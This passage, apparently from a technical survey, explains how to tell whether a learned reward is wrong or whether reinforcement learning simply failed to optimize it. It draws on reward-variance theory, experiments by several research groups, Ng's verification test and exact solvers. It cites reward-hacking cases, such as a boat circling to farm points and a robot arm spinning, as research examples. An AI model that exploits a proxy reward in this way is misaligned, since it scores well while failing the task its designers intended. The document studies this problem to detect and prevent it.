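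The main theorem gives a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, whether we measure reward with R or R̂. The bound is proportional to v^(−1/3), where v is the average variance of the training reward at the start. Cutting the variance from 1 to 0.0001 therefore multiplies the bound by about 21.5. The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient, which tells the algorithm how to change the policy, shrinks as the variance does. That result alone would allow a slow start followed by rapid progress, so Razin and colleagues also show that the gradient can't grow quickly when the variance is low. The theorem assumes very small training steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples.

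The paper also proves that a reward can rank answers correctly and still train a policy slowly. In a simplified model where the policy has a separate adjustable number for each answer, it constructs two rewards for any starting policy. One ranks every pair of answers correctly but makes training arbitrarily slow. The other ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores one good answer clearly above the rest. Training on this second reward raises the true reward quickly if the starting policy gives that answer often enough.

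Their main experiment tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, served as the true reward. They used its judgments to train five reward models, which differed in how many of their training comparisons came from Pythia's own answers. They made a sixth reward by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts, which flattens the reward without changing the ranking of any two answers to the same prompt.

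Multiplying a reward by 10 multiplies its variance by 100, so they first put all the rewards on a common scale. They drew ten answers to each of 500 prompts and, for each reward, subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation over all 5,000 answers. This makes the total variance 1, and the reward variance is then the share that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which can't help the model choose an answer.

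| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% of comparisons from Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 0.660 |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 |
| ArmoRM, flattened on half the prompts | 0.111 | 1.000 |
| ArmoRM (stand-in for the true reward) | 0.256 | 1.000 |

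In one experiment, researchers trained three policies on each reward for six epochs, or passes through the prompts. Although the flattened reward was perfectly accurate, it raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate learned rewards did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward could work better than training directly on ArmoRM, which served as the true reward. With longer training, the true return of policies trained on learned rewards levelled off sooner and could fall. A researcher who stops after one epoch can therefore find a negative gap and conclude that the learned reward is better than the true one, but longer training can reverse the result.

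Across the six reward models other than ArmoRM, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. These correlations are based on only six reward models, including the flattened reward, which the researchers built to separate accuracy from variance. They note that the relationship with accuracy depends on which reward models an experiment includes.

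Some of the shortfall under the flattened reward comes from the training objective rather than from slow learning, and would remain even with a perfect optimizer. As is usual for language models, the objective included a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. On half the prompts, the reward is a thousand times smaller and can hardly outweigh this penalty, so the best policy for the combined objective is close to the starting one. According to the paper, changing the strength of the penalty made no noticeable difference to the trends, which suggests that the penalty isn't the whole explanation.

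Giving both arms the same starting policy doesn't remove the problem, because reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward. Razin and colleagues prove that training on one reward can be much faster than training on another from some starting policies and much slower from others, even if the policies all start with the same true return. They also trained several Pythia and Llama models on four public reward models, and found that which reward model raised true reward the most depended on the starting model. One of the four had the highest reward variance for every starting model, and training on it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate to raise true reward the most.

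### How mediocre outputs trap policy gradient

Features of a reward other than its variance also matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong reward for a single output can speed up or slow down training, depending on how likely the starting policy is to produce that output.

The analysis uses a softmax policy, which gives each output a number called a logit and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In the simplest case, policy gradient changes an output's logit at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. The logit of an output that the policy rarely produces therefore rises slowly, even if the output's reward is high.

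Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%. A mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%. The remaining 69 outputs each have a reward of −1 and a probability of 1%. Training on the true reward then goes as follows:

1. The average reward is 0.01 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.69 × 1 = −0.44, so the best output has an advantage of 1.44 and the mediocre one 1.24.
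2. The best output's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014. The mediocre output's logit rises at 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.372, about 26 times as fast.
3. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the mediocre output's rapid growth reduces the best output's probability, even though the best output's logit is rising.
4. As the mediocre output's probability approaches 1, the average reward approaches 0.8 and the mediocre output's advantage approaches 0. The best output still has an advantage of about 0.2. But if its probability has fallen to 0.1%, its logit rises at a rate of only 0.0002, so training almost stops.

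Suppose a learned reward wrongly gives the mediocre output −1. The average reward at the start becomes −0.98, and only the best output scores above that average, so its probability rises from the beginning. The learned reward is misaligned because it ranks policies differently from the true one, but both rewards have the same optimal policy, so M is 0. If training stops while the policy trained on the true reward is still stuck, T is about 0.2, L is close to 0 and the gap is about −0.2.

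Shang and colleagues ran this experiment with the same three reward values and exact gradients. Policies trained on the true reward first concentrated on the mediocre output and stalled, while policies trained on the erroneous reward moved directly to the best one. The delay was longer when the best output started with a lower probability. Shang and colleagues saw similar trends when they estimated the gradients from samples.

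They also prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. If p is the starting probability of the best output, escaping the trap takes time at least proportional to p^(−14/13), whereas training on the erroneous reward takes time at most proportional to 1/p. The ratio of these bounds grows slowly as p shrinks. It is about 2.9 when p is one in a million, ignoring constants, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee a large difference at realistic probabilities.

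The trap can just as easily affect training on the learned reward. Suppose every output except the best has a true reward of −1, and R̂ wrongly gives 0.8 to the one with a starting probability of 30%. Training on R̂ stalls on that output, while training on R reaches the best one. M is 0 and L is about 2, so the return gap of 2 comes entirely from training.

Shang and colleagues divide reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial, and use these categories to adjust accuracy measures for reward models. The last column of the table applies the categories to the decomposition.

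| Error in the learned reward | Effect on training | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Low reward for a mediocre output that the policy often produces | Beneficial, because it avoids the trap | T can exceed L, which makes the gap negative |
| Wrong reward that is still below the policy's starting average | Usually benign, unless the output is the best one | Little or none |
| Wrong reward for an output that the starting policy almost never produces | Benign if training is short enough | M can be large while the gap is near 0 |
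| Middling reward for a bad output that the policy often produces | Harmful, because it sets the trap | L can be large while M is 0 |
| Highest reward for a bad output | Harmful, because it can lead to reward hacking | M is above 0 |

The error on rarely produced outputs is the most worrying for anyone reassured by a small gap. Suppose R̂ gives its highest reward to a disastrous answer that the starting policy almost never produces. M is then large, but the policies trained on R and R̂ stay close together, and the gap is almost 0. The theorem behind this category covers only a limited training time, and for it to cover longer training, the output has to be rarer. A larger training budget or a different starting model could therefore expose the error.

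These results come from a simplified model with one prompt and fixed features for each output. In that model, the effect of a mediocre output also depends on its similarity to the best one. A similar output may not delay the policy in reaching the best one, while an output whose features point the opposite way may keep the policy from ever reaching it.

A second experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B. Each prompt came with two extra constraints on the response, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint the response met, and the other gave 1 only if it met both. Responses that meet both constraints are optimal under either reward. But when the model started out much more likely to meet one constraint than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the starting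 probabilities were similar, both rewards tended to work well. The pattern had exceptions, including cases where partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

If how hard a reward is to learn from depends on the algorithm, changing the algorithm should change how rewards rank. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested this with handwritten rewards. The paper defines a reward as overfitted if it beats some alternative with the algorithm and settings its designer tried, but does worse than that alternative across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

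Booth and colleagues studied an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. True success is the number of steps, out of 200 in each episode, on which the agent isn't hungry. Each reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers tested 5,196 of these functions with Q-learning, training ten agents for each function and setting. They ranked the functions by true success over the whole of training, then measured how well the rankings under different settings agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and 0 for no relationship.

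τ was only 0.11 between two learning rates, which control how far each update moves the estimates, and 0.04 to 0.12 between pairs of discount factors. The learning-rate result is more direct evidence about optimization failure, because changing the discount factor can also change which policy is optimal.

They then compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions that experts had written. In easy layouts of the grid, all 107 had the desired optimal policy, so M was 0 in those layouts. Even so, τ was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms. PPO and A2C agreed somewhat more, with a τ of 0.25. For both, the best reward function was the true measure itself. In each of the other five pairs, the two algorithms had different best reward functions.

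With one reward function, DDQN, a variant of DQN, collected 232,055 successful steps over 5,000 episodes, while A2C collected 107. The researchers had chosen this case because it was extreme, so we would expect a smaller difference if it were repeated. In 30 new runs, DDQN still averaged about 139,000 and A2C about 15,000. These totals depend on how fast the agent learns as well as how good its final policy is, so they don't directly measure differences in return.

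The expert study shows how this arises in practice. Thirty people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. All the available algorithms could learn from the true measure, but 97% of them shaped the reward anyway. To test for overfitting, Booth and colleagues ran all the submitted and discarded reward functions with three standard algorithms. They counted a submission as overfitted if a function the participant had discarded beat it by more than 20,000 successful steps with at least one algorithm. By this fairly lenient standard, 15 of the 22 eligible participants (68%) had overfitted. One participant had discarded a reward function that earned 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that earned 1,031.

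A separate check for misalignment used value iteration, which computes a nearly optimal policy directly and was feasible because the grid is small. In this check, 53% of the participants had submitted rewards whose optimal policy was wrong in at least one layout. One such reward made it optimal to keep drinking water forever. Value iteration could be used to detect this fault because it doesn't depend on whether a learning algorithm succeeds.

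Overfitting can bias the return gap towards one reward even when both are trained with the same algorithm. If a designer has adjusted R̂ until it works with PPO, a comparison under PPO makes R̂ look better than it would under most other algorithms. If the algorithm's settings come from earlier work on R, they may favour R instead. Repeating the comparison with different algorithms can reveal this dependence.

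### When ease of training is part of the goal

Some researchers would object that this argument overlooks what a reward function is for. A company that will train one model with one algorithm and a fixed budget needs a reward that produces good behaviour under those conditions. A slightly wrong reward that trains well is more useful to the company than one that describes the goal perfectly but leaves the policy unchanged. Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues both conclude that we should evaluate a reward together with the policy it will train.

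The decomposition supports this view when the company only needs to choose which policy to use. The company then cares about M + L, the regret of that policy, and doesn't need to separate the two terms. If it compares two learned rewards against the same policy trained on R, T appears in both gaps and cancels exactly. Apart from sampling noise, the reward with the smaller gap is the better choice for that algorithm, budget and starting policy.

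It is a mistake to read the result as a fact about the reward alone. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the true problem and once as a setting of the algorithm that helps it learn. The designer can then shape the training reward freely and still judge the result by a fixed standard. A good score shows only that the training reward works with that algorithm, so the designer has to test it again after changing the algorithm, the budget or the starting policy.

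That test matters most when L is negative, as it is for the kitchen robot that never finds the sweeping movement. A company that plans to keep using the same algorithm may find the robot's learned reward acceptable, but if the company upgraded the algorithm, the robot would throw the dishes away.

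## The first test: score both policies with both rewards

The return gap uses only the true return of each policy. A researcher who has run the comparison also has the learned reward R̂ and recordings of both policies, so they can score the same runs with R̂ without any new training. The four average returns form a two-by-two table, with a row for each policy and a column for each reward.

The R̂ scores distinguish two cases that the gap can't. Suppose the kitchen robot clears the whole table after training on R (behaviour A) but carries off only the cups after training on R̂ (behaviour B). If A scores higher than B on R̂, the algorithm failed to find a behaviour that R̂ rates above B. If B scores higher than A, R̂ ranks the two behaviours in the wrong order.

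### The optimization verification test

In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a practical guide to building machine learning systems, Ng (2018) calls this check the optimization verification test and introduces it with speech recognition. The system can score any possible sentence, for example by the probability that it is the correct transcription of an audio clip, and it outputs the highest-scoring sentence it finds. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000^N sentences of N words, far too many to try, so the system uses an approximate search that may miss the highest-scoring sentence overall.

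Suppose someone says "I love machine learning" and the system outputs "I love robots". Ng scores both sentences:

- If the correct sentence scores higher, the search is at fault, because it passed over a sentence with a better score.
- If the correct sentence scores lower or the same, the scoring function is at fault.

Ng repeats the check for every error in a set of test examples and counts the results. If the scoring function causes 95% of the errors and the search causes 5%, even a much better search would realistically remove only about 5% of them.

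The same test applies to reinforcement learning, with the reward function as the score and the algorithm as the search. Ng's example is a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off. An engineer writes a reward for safe, smooth landings, but the trained helicopter lands less safely and smoothly than a human pilot. If the pilot's landing earns a higher reward than the helicopter's, the engineer should work on the algorithm, and otherwise on the reward. The pilot doesn't have to be optimal, only better than the trained helicopter.

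*Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Ng, puts another check before this test. If the policy flies well in simulation but badly on the real helicopter, the simulator is at fault. Simulator error is a third possible cause of failure whenever researchers train a policy in one environment and evaluate it in another.

### What each outcome proves

The usual comparison replaces the pilot with π_R, the policy trained on the true reward. The table shows what each pair of rankings implies if all four scores are exact.

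| | R̂ scores π_R higher | R̂ scores π_R̂ at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| **R scores π_R higher** | Training on R̂ failed | R̂ misorders or ties the pair |
| **R scores π_R̂ higher** | Both training runs failed, and R̂ misorders the pair | Training on R failed |

If π_R has a higher learned return than π_R̂, then π_R̂ can't be optimal for R̂, and optimization failed, however good or bad R̂ is. The only condition is that the agent could have followed the reference policy with the same observations and actions. A pilot who can see a gust coming may score higher than any policy available to a helicopter without that information.

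If the reference policy is better under R, but R̂ scores π_R̂ at least as high as the reference, then R̂ ranks the two policies differently from R and is misaligned. This doesn't prove that training on R̂ succeeded, because another policy may score even higher under R̂.

One misordered pair also doesn't show that the misalignment is serious. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They prove that over all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose actions at random, an imperfect proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. Almost every learned reward therefore misorders some pair of policies. A pair that training produced is still only one pair, but it is more worrying than an arbitrary one because it arose while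 the algorithm was raising R̂.

The bottom row of the table covers negative return gaps, where training on R fell short and π_R̂ becomes the reference.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) report all four scores for several simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They learned rewards from synthetic comparisons, trained policies on those rewards for a million steps, and averaged the scores over three seeds. The robots include Reacher, an arm that must touch a target, and HalfCheetah, which runs.

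| Task and number of comparisons | Learned return of π_R̂ | Learned return of π_R | True return of π_R̂ | True return of π_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 52,326 | 45.0 | 3.4 | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| HalfCheetah, 780 | 1,608 | 1,101 | 1,627 | 3,447 |
| HalfCheetah, 7,140 | 684 | 676 | 2,968 | 3,447 |
| HalfCheetah, 52,326 | 191 | 816 | 1,237 | 3,447 |

The Reacher arm trained on R̂ folds up and spins. R̂ gives this behavior a much higher score than reaching for the target, although it ordered 96.6% of the held-out test pairs correctly. Tien and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning did not cause the poor performance. The scores show that R̂ ranks spinning and reaching in the wrong order, but they don't rule out that the algorithm could have found a policy with an even higher R̂ score.

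The HalfCheetah rows show why the learned returns are worth computing. The reward learned from 780 comparisons misorders the two policies. The reward learned from 52,326 orders them correctly, but the algorithm failed to optimize it. Someone who saw only the return gaps, 1,820 for the first reward and 2,210 for the second, might think that more data had made the reward slightly worse. Tien and colleagues also distinguish these two failures, and add that better-tuned training on the second reward could reasonably be expected to give a good policy, though the scores don't guarantee this.

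### When fixing the algorithm makes things worse

Behaviours A, B and C have true returns of 10, 4 and 0. In C, the kitchen robot sweeps everything into the bin. Suppose their returns under R̂ are 7, 5 and 9. Training on R produced A, and training on R̂ produced B.

R̂ scores A above B, so by Ng's rule the algorithm is at fault. This is correct because B isn't optimal for R̂. But a perfect algorithm would find C, and the true return would fall from 4 to 0. M is 10, but the test doesn't detect this because nobody has scored C.

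A real case comes from machine translation, where a system gives each possible translation a probability and usually looks for the most probable one with beam search, which keeps only a few partial translations at a time. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built a search that always finds the most probable translation. Adding a word never raises a translation's probability, so their program can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

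They compared the two searches on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. Beam search with ten candidates failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, yet its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 30.3. The exact search always found the most probable translation, but its BLEU score was 2.1. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences.

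A translation model can give a good translation a higher probability than beam search's output, but give the empty translation a higher probability than either. Ng's test would attribute the error to the search, but a perfect search would return the empty translation. A larger beam has a milder form of this effect, with fewer search errors but translations that are too short.

### When the reward gets the blame for bad training

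The opposite mistake can occur when the reference is better than π_R̂ but not optimal. Suppose R̂ scores A, B and C at 10, 1 and 3, and that training on R reached B while training on R̂ reached C.

A is optimal under both rewards, so M is 0 and the regret of 10 comes entirely from the algorithm's failure to find A. By Ng's rule, however, the reward is at fault, because R̂ scores C above B even though B has the higher true return. More human comparisons might correct that order, but a better algorithm would get the robot to clear the table with the current reward.

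This can't happen if the reference is the only optimal policy for R. If the reference scores below π_R̂ under R̂, it isn't optimal for R̂. Some other policy is, and every other policy has a lower true return, so M is above 0. If the two policies score the same under R̂, either a third policy scores higher, and M is above 0 for the same reason, or both are optimal for R̂, and M is above 0 by the worst-case convention for ties.

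This argument works only if the reference is the only optimum. Suppose stacking the dishes by size and stacking them by colour both have a true return of 10. Under R̂, stacking by size scores 3, stacking by colour scores 10 and C scores 5. If training on R̂ reached C and the reference stacks by size, the test attributes the failure to the reward, even though the optimal policy for R̂ stacks by colour and M is 0.

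Jueng's grid avoids this difficulty. Even if several routes to the goal are equally short, editing the pit reward doesn't change the return of any of them, so any one can serve as the optimal reference. When the pit reward is +5, the reference route scores higher than the walk into the pit, so training failed. When the pit reward is +20, the route scores lower, so the reward is at fault.

An optimal reference doesn't make the opposite verdict more informative. In the example with scores of 7, 5 and 9, the reference was already optimal for R, and the test still gave no warning about C. The test also doesn't measure M. If R̂ scores A at 7 and C at 9, but gives its highest score of 12 to a behaviour with a true return of 9.9, then by the test the reward is at fault, even though M is only 0.1.

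### Choosing the reference

Using the policy trained on R takes no extra work, since the usual comparison already includes it. But training on R may have failed too, as it did in the example where the reference was B.

Using a human demonstration doesn't require R, only agreement that the human did better. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared, without finishing the race. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, so if the aim is to finish the race, the game's score ranks the agent and the humans in the wrong order.

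That comparison alone would leave open whether a more skilful racer could outscore the agent. But the agent also scored higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way, so comparing it with a better racer who did so wouldn't have changed the verdict. Perfectly optimizing the score wouldn't produce a normal race either.

A researcher can also write a reference policy by hand, as a program. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tried this during part of its development work, checking before training that each candidate reward gave a scripted expert a higher score than a random policy. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates and was removed. Almost any sensible reward gives an expert a higher score than random movement, so passing this check is weak evidence that a reward is good.

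Luo and colleagues chose a harder comparison for their drawer-opening robot. Before training, they ran the initial policy and checked how Robometer, the learned reward, scored the robot's mistakes. Runs that opened the wrong drawer averaged 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all runs. They reasoned that training makes an outcome more common if it scores above the runs it can replace. This check and its counterpart for stacking cubes predicted correctly in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. The check took 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 to train once, but it requires a label for each run's outcome.

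### BIRD's scripted policies

Scripted policies can also show that a reward permits bad behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, an October 2026 benchmark for methods that use language models to write rewards. Two of its researchers checked whether high benchmark scores meant good behaviour by watching clips of trained policies and rating how fully each one completed its task and how natural it looked.

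The clearest case is HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. Its handwritten reward is called the reference reward. For walking, this reward multiplies terms for upright posture, a speed near one metre per second and low effort. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of this reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. On both tasks, some policies flailed frantically.

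To test whether the strangeness came from reinforcement learning, which is known for finding odd solutions, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned a reference reward comparable to that of the trained policies. Since no learning algorithm produced these movements, their high scores show that the reward itself allows them.

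A behaviour's score doesn't depend on how anyone found the behaviour, so the nine trained policies were already evidence that some strange gaits score well under the reward. The scripts also show that such gaits aren't rare accidents that only long training can find. They don't show that the reward ranks strange gaits above natural ones. That would require a natural walk to score lower than the hopping. If a natural walk scored higher than every strange gait, the optimal policy could still be to walk properly.

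The human ratings come from only two people, both authors on the paper. But 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench were the lowest possible, so a larger panel would probably agree.

### Scoring what the algorithm actually optimized

The test is valid only if the learned returns use the same objective as training. In language model training, for example, a reference answer may have a higher learned reward than the trained model's answer but a much larger penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If the researcher leaves out the penalty, the algorithm appears to have failed even when it found the best policy for the combined objective.

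Human comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, which can also affect the result. Suppose a reference policy finishes in 50 steps with an average learned reward of 0.5, and π_R̂ takes 200 steps with an average of 0.1. Ignoring discounting, the reference scores 25 and π_R̂ scores 20. Adding 0.1 to the reward for every step changes the scores to 30 and 40, so π_R̂ now scores higher. The scores must therefore use the final version of R̂, with the scaling and discount factor that the algorithm used.

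Learned rewards are also unreliable on behaviour unlike their training data. The test is still valid, since the algorithm optimized R̂ with all its errors, but this unreliability affects what to do next. Suppose a reward fitted to clips of a clumsy robot gives a low score to a skilled human demonstration. That score is wrong, but the reward may still correctly rank everything the robot can currently do.

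In Tien and colleagues' experiments, the unfamiliar behaviour came from the policy trained on R̂. They made their training comparisons from runs of the reference policy, which was trained on R, with varying amounts of random action mixed in. The data therefore covered the reference's behaviour, but optimizing R̂ pushed the Reacher arm into fast spinning that the data hardly covered. Speed was weakly correlated with reward in the data, and R̂ extended this pattern to speeds where it no longer held. When only the reference's behaviour is well covered, the natural next step is to collect comparisons that include runs of the policy trained on R̂.

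### Sampling error in both columns

The verdict depends on the signs of two differences, and all four scores are averages over a limited number of runs. HalfCheetah with 7,140 comparisons is too close to call, because the learned returns of 684 and 676 come from only three seeds. Ng's rule counts an exact tie against the scoring function, which makes sense for a speech recognizer that must pick out the correct sentence, but a near tie between two noisy averages is not evidence against the reward.

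A single run can also mislead. If the wind varies, one lucky landing by the pilot may score above the trained helicopter's average even if no policy does better on average. Starting both policies from the same states and with the same random disturbances removes some of this noise.

Two of Luo and colleagues' drawer studies show that either column can be the uncertain one. The table gives the differences, with 95% intervals, between the results of training on Robometer and those of training on the true signal (Robometer minus true signal). The true signal is the simulator's record of task completion.

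| Starting policy | Difference in success rate (points) | Difference in Robometer score |
|---|---|---|
| Not previously trained on a learned reward | −3.7 (−7.6 to 0.0) | +0.075 (0.043 to 0.107) |
| Previously trained on learned rewards | −4.9 (−7.9 to −1.9) | +0.006 (−0.016 to 0.028) |

In the first study, Robometer clearly gives higher scores to the policies trained on it, but the data barely establish that those policies are worse at the task. If they were better, the table would show a failure to optimize the true signal, not a misordered pair. In the second study, the policies trained on the true signal are clearly better at the task, but the data don't establish which policies Robometer scores higher, so we can't tell from this test whether the reward or its optimization is at fault.

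Averages can also combine runs with different problems. Suppose that, in the kitchen where R̂ scores A, B and C at 7, 5 and 9, five runs trained on R̂ reach B and five reach C. Their average return under R̂ is 7, the same as the reference's. Scored separately, the runs that reached B show that training failed, and those that reached C show that R̂ misorders A and C.

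## Replacing reinforcement learning with an optimizer whose result is known

The verification test can show that training on R̂ failed, but not what a successful run would have produced. A researcher can find that out by replacing the reinforcement learning algorithm with an optimizer that provably reaches the optimum, or one whose output follows a known formula. L and T are then zero or measurable, and the rest of the gap comes from the reward.

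### Solving a small environment exactly

Value iteration computes an optimal policy from a complete list of states, actions and transition probabilities:

1. Give every state a value of 0.
2. In each state, work out for every action the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The highest of these totals is the state's new value.
3. Repeat step 2 until no value changes by more than a small threshold.
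4. In each state, choose the action with the highest total.

Suppose the lobby robot's learned reward adds 1 to the true reward on every step. It gives 3 for the near room, 6 for the far room, and 1 for stepping into the corridor or standing still there. Comparisons of equally long clips can't rule this reward out, because they don't determine a reward's zero point. Value iteration gives:

| Sweep | Lobby under R | Corridor under R | Lobby under R̂ | Corridor under R̂ |
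|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5 | 6.76 | 6.76 |
| Limit | 4.5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Under R, the values stop changing after two sweeps and the robot walks to the far room. Under R̂, standing still in the corridor forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, more than the 6 for entering the far room, so the optimal policy walks into the corridor and stays there. Its true return is 0, so M is 4.5.

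The R̂ values approach 10 without reaching it, so stopping at the threshold leaves a small error. If the last sweep changed no value by more than δ, the policy's learned return is within 2γδ/(1 − γ) of the optimum. With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.018.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two assumptions about how people choose between clips. The usual assumption is that people compare the clips' total rewards. The alternative is that they compare how far the actions in each clip fall short of optimal ones. The researchers fitted a reward under each assumption, used value iteration to find the optimal policy for that reward, and measured the policy's return under the true reward. They scaled the returns so that a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1, and counted anything above 0.9 as near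 optimal.

On 100 randomly generated delivery grids with synthetic preferences, the alternative assumption led to near-optimal policies more often at every data set size. On a ten-by-ten grid with 1,812 human preferences, both assumptions worked when there was plenty of data, but the alternative succeeded more often when there was little. Value iteration solved every reward, so the differences can't be due to one reward being easier to learn from. The constant in the lobby example also caused trouble in practice. In grids where episodes can end at different times, the usual method failed catastrophically until the researchers added a workaround.

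When several actions tie, their policy picks among them at random, which amounts to averaging over the tied policies. In a small environment, a researcher can instead compute the full range of true returns across those policies. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Expected return under any reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so linear programming can find the lowest and highest true return among all policies that are optimal for R̂, which gives M as a range. Applied to all policies that fall short of the optimum on R̂ by at most 0.018, linear programming also gives a bound on L.

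Only toy problems can be solved exactly. A robot arm with six joints, each with 100 possible positions and 100 possible speeds, has 10²⁴ states. A simplified copy of the task may be solvable, but it can leave out the situations where the learned reward is wrong, such as camera images taken in poor light.

### Planning with a simulator

If a simulator can restart from any state, a planner can try sequences of actions and keep the one with the highest return under the learned reward, without listing every state. Simulated benchmarks suit this approach because the simulator is the environment, so the only error left is in the search.

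One source of search error is that a planner looks only a limited number of steps ahead. With the lobby robot's learned reward, the best plan of fixed length is to stand in the corridor until the last step and then enter the far room:

| Steps planned | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.40 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 8.45 | 1.94 |
| 50 | 9.98 | 0.03 |

With two steps, the robot behaves perfectly according to the true reward, and a researcher who stopped there would approve R̂. The researcher could not detect the problem from the learned return of 6.4 without also knowing how much higher the return could be.

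The remedy is an upper bound on the best possible learned return. No step earns more than 6, so rewards after step 50 can add at most 0.9⁵⁰ × 6/(1 − 0.9) = 0.31. The optimum therefore lies between 9.98 and 10.29. In environments with random events, letting the planner see those events in advance also gives an upper bound, because extra information can't lower the best achievable return. If the bounds are far apart, the researcher doesn't yet know whether the planner has optimized the reward.

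Outside simulated benchmarks, the simulator may also be wrong, and a planner can exploit its errors as easily as errors in the reward. If the simulator's transition probabilities are wrong by at most 1% at each step, the standard worst-case bound on the error in a policy's return is γ × 0.01 × 6/(1 − γ)². For the lobby robot this is 5.4, more than half the optimal learned return. Such bounds are usually too loose to be useful, so it is better to run the plans for R and R̂ in the real environment and check whether their returns match the simulator's predictions.

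### Best-of-n sampling

With a language model, we can use the reward to choose among outputs instead of using it to train the policy. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from a fixed starting policy π_ref, scores each with the reward, and keeps the highest-scoring one. It uses no gradients and can't get stuck in a local optimum.

Best-of-n also removes the effect of reward variance, since only the ranking of the candidates matters. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward, meaning one that ranks every pair of outputs correctly, is always optimal for best-of-n, because it picks the candidate with the highest true reward from whatever the policy draws. The flattened version of ArmoRM that trained Pythia so slowly would therefore choose as well as the original. If R and R̂ choose from the same candidates, the gap can't be negative, and a positive gap always means that R̂ ranked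 some candidates wrongly.

Suppose the kitchen robot's starting policy produces A (clearing the table) 20% of the time, B (carrying off the cups) 79% and C (sweeping everything into the bin) 1%. Their true returns are 10, 4 and 0, and their learned returns are 7, 5 and 9. R̂ selects C if at least one of the n candidates is C, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. It selects B only if all n candidates are B, which has probability 0.79ⁿ, and it selects A in all other cases.

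| n | True return when R chooses | True return when R̂ chooses | Gap | KL divergence when R̂ chooses | log n − (n−1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.16 | 5.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.36 | 8.48 | 0.88 | 1.15 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 3.66 | 6.34 | 2.85 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 | 4.60 | 5.91 |

At n = 10, the learned reward looks good because the optimizer usually finds A and rarely encounters C, but at n = 1,000 the optimizer almost always finds C.

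The last two columns measure how far selection has moved the policy. The KL divergence of a policy π from π_ref is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over outputs y drawn from π, and it is 0 when the two policies are the same. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n−1)/n, a formula that many papers state as the exact value. For n = 16 the formula gives 1.84, but if π_ref has just two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n candidates. If no output has a probability above δ under π_ref, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is about 0.0005 when n = 16 and δ is one in a million.

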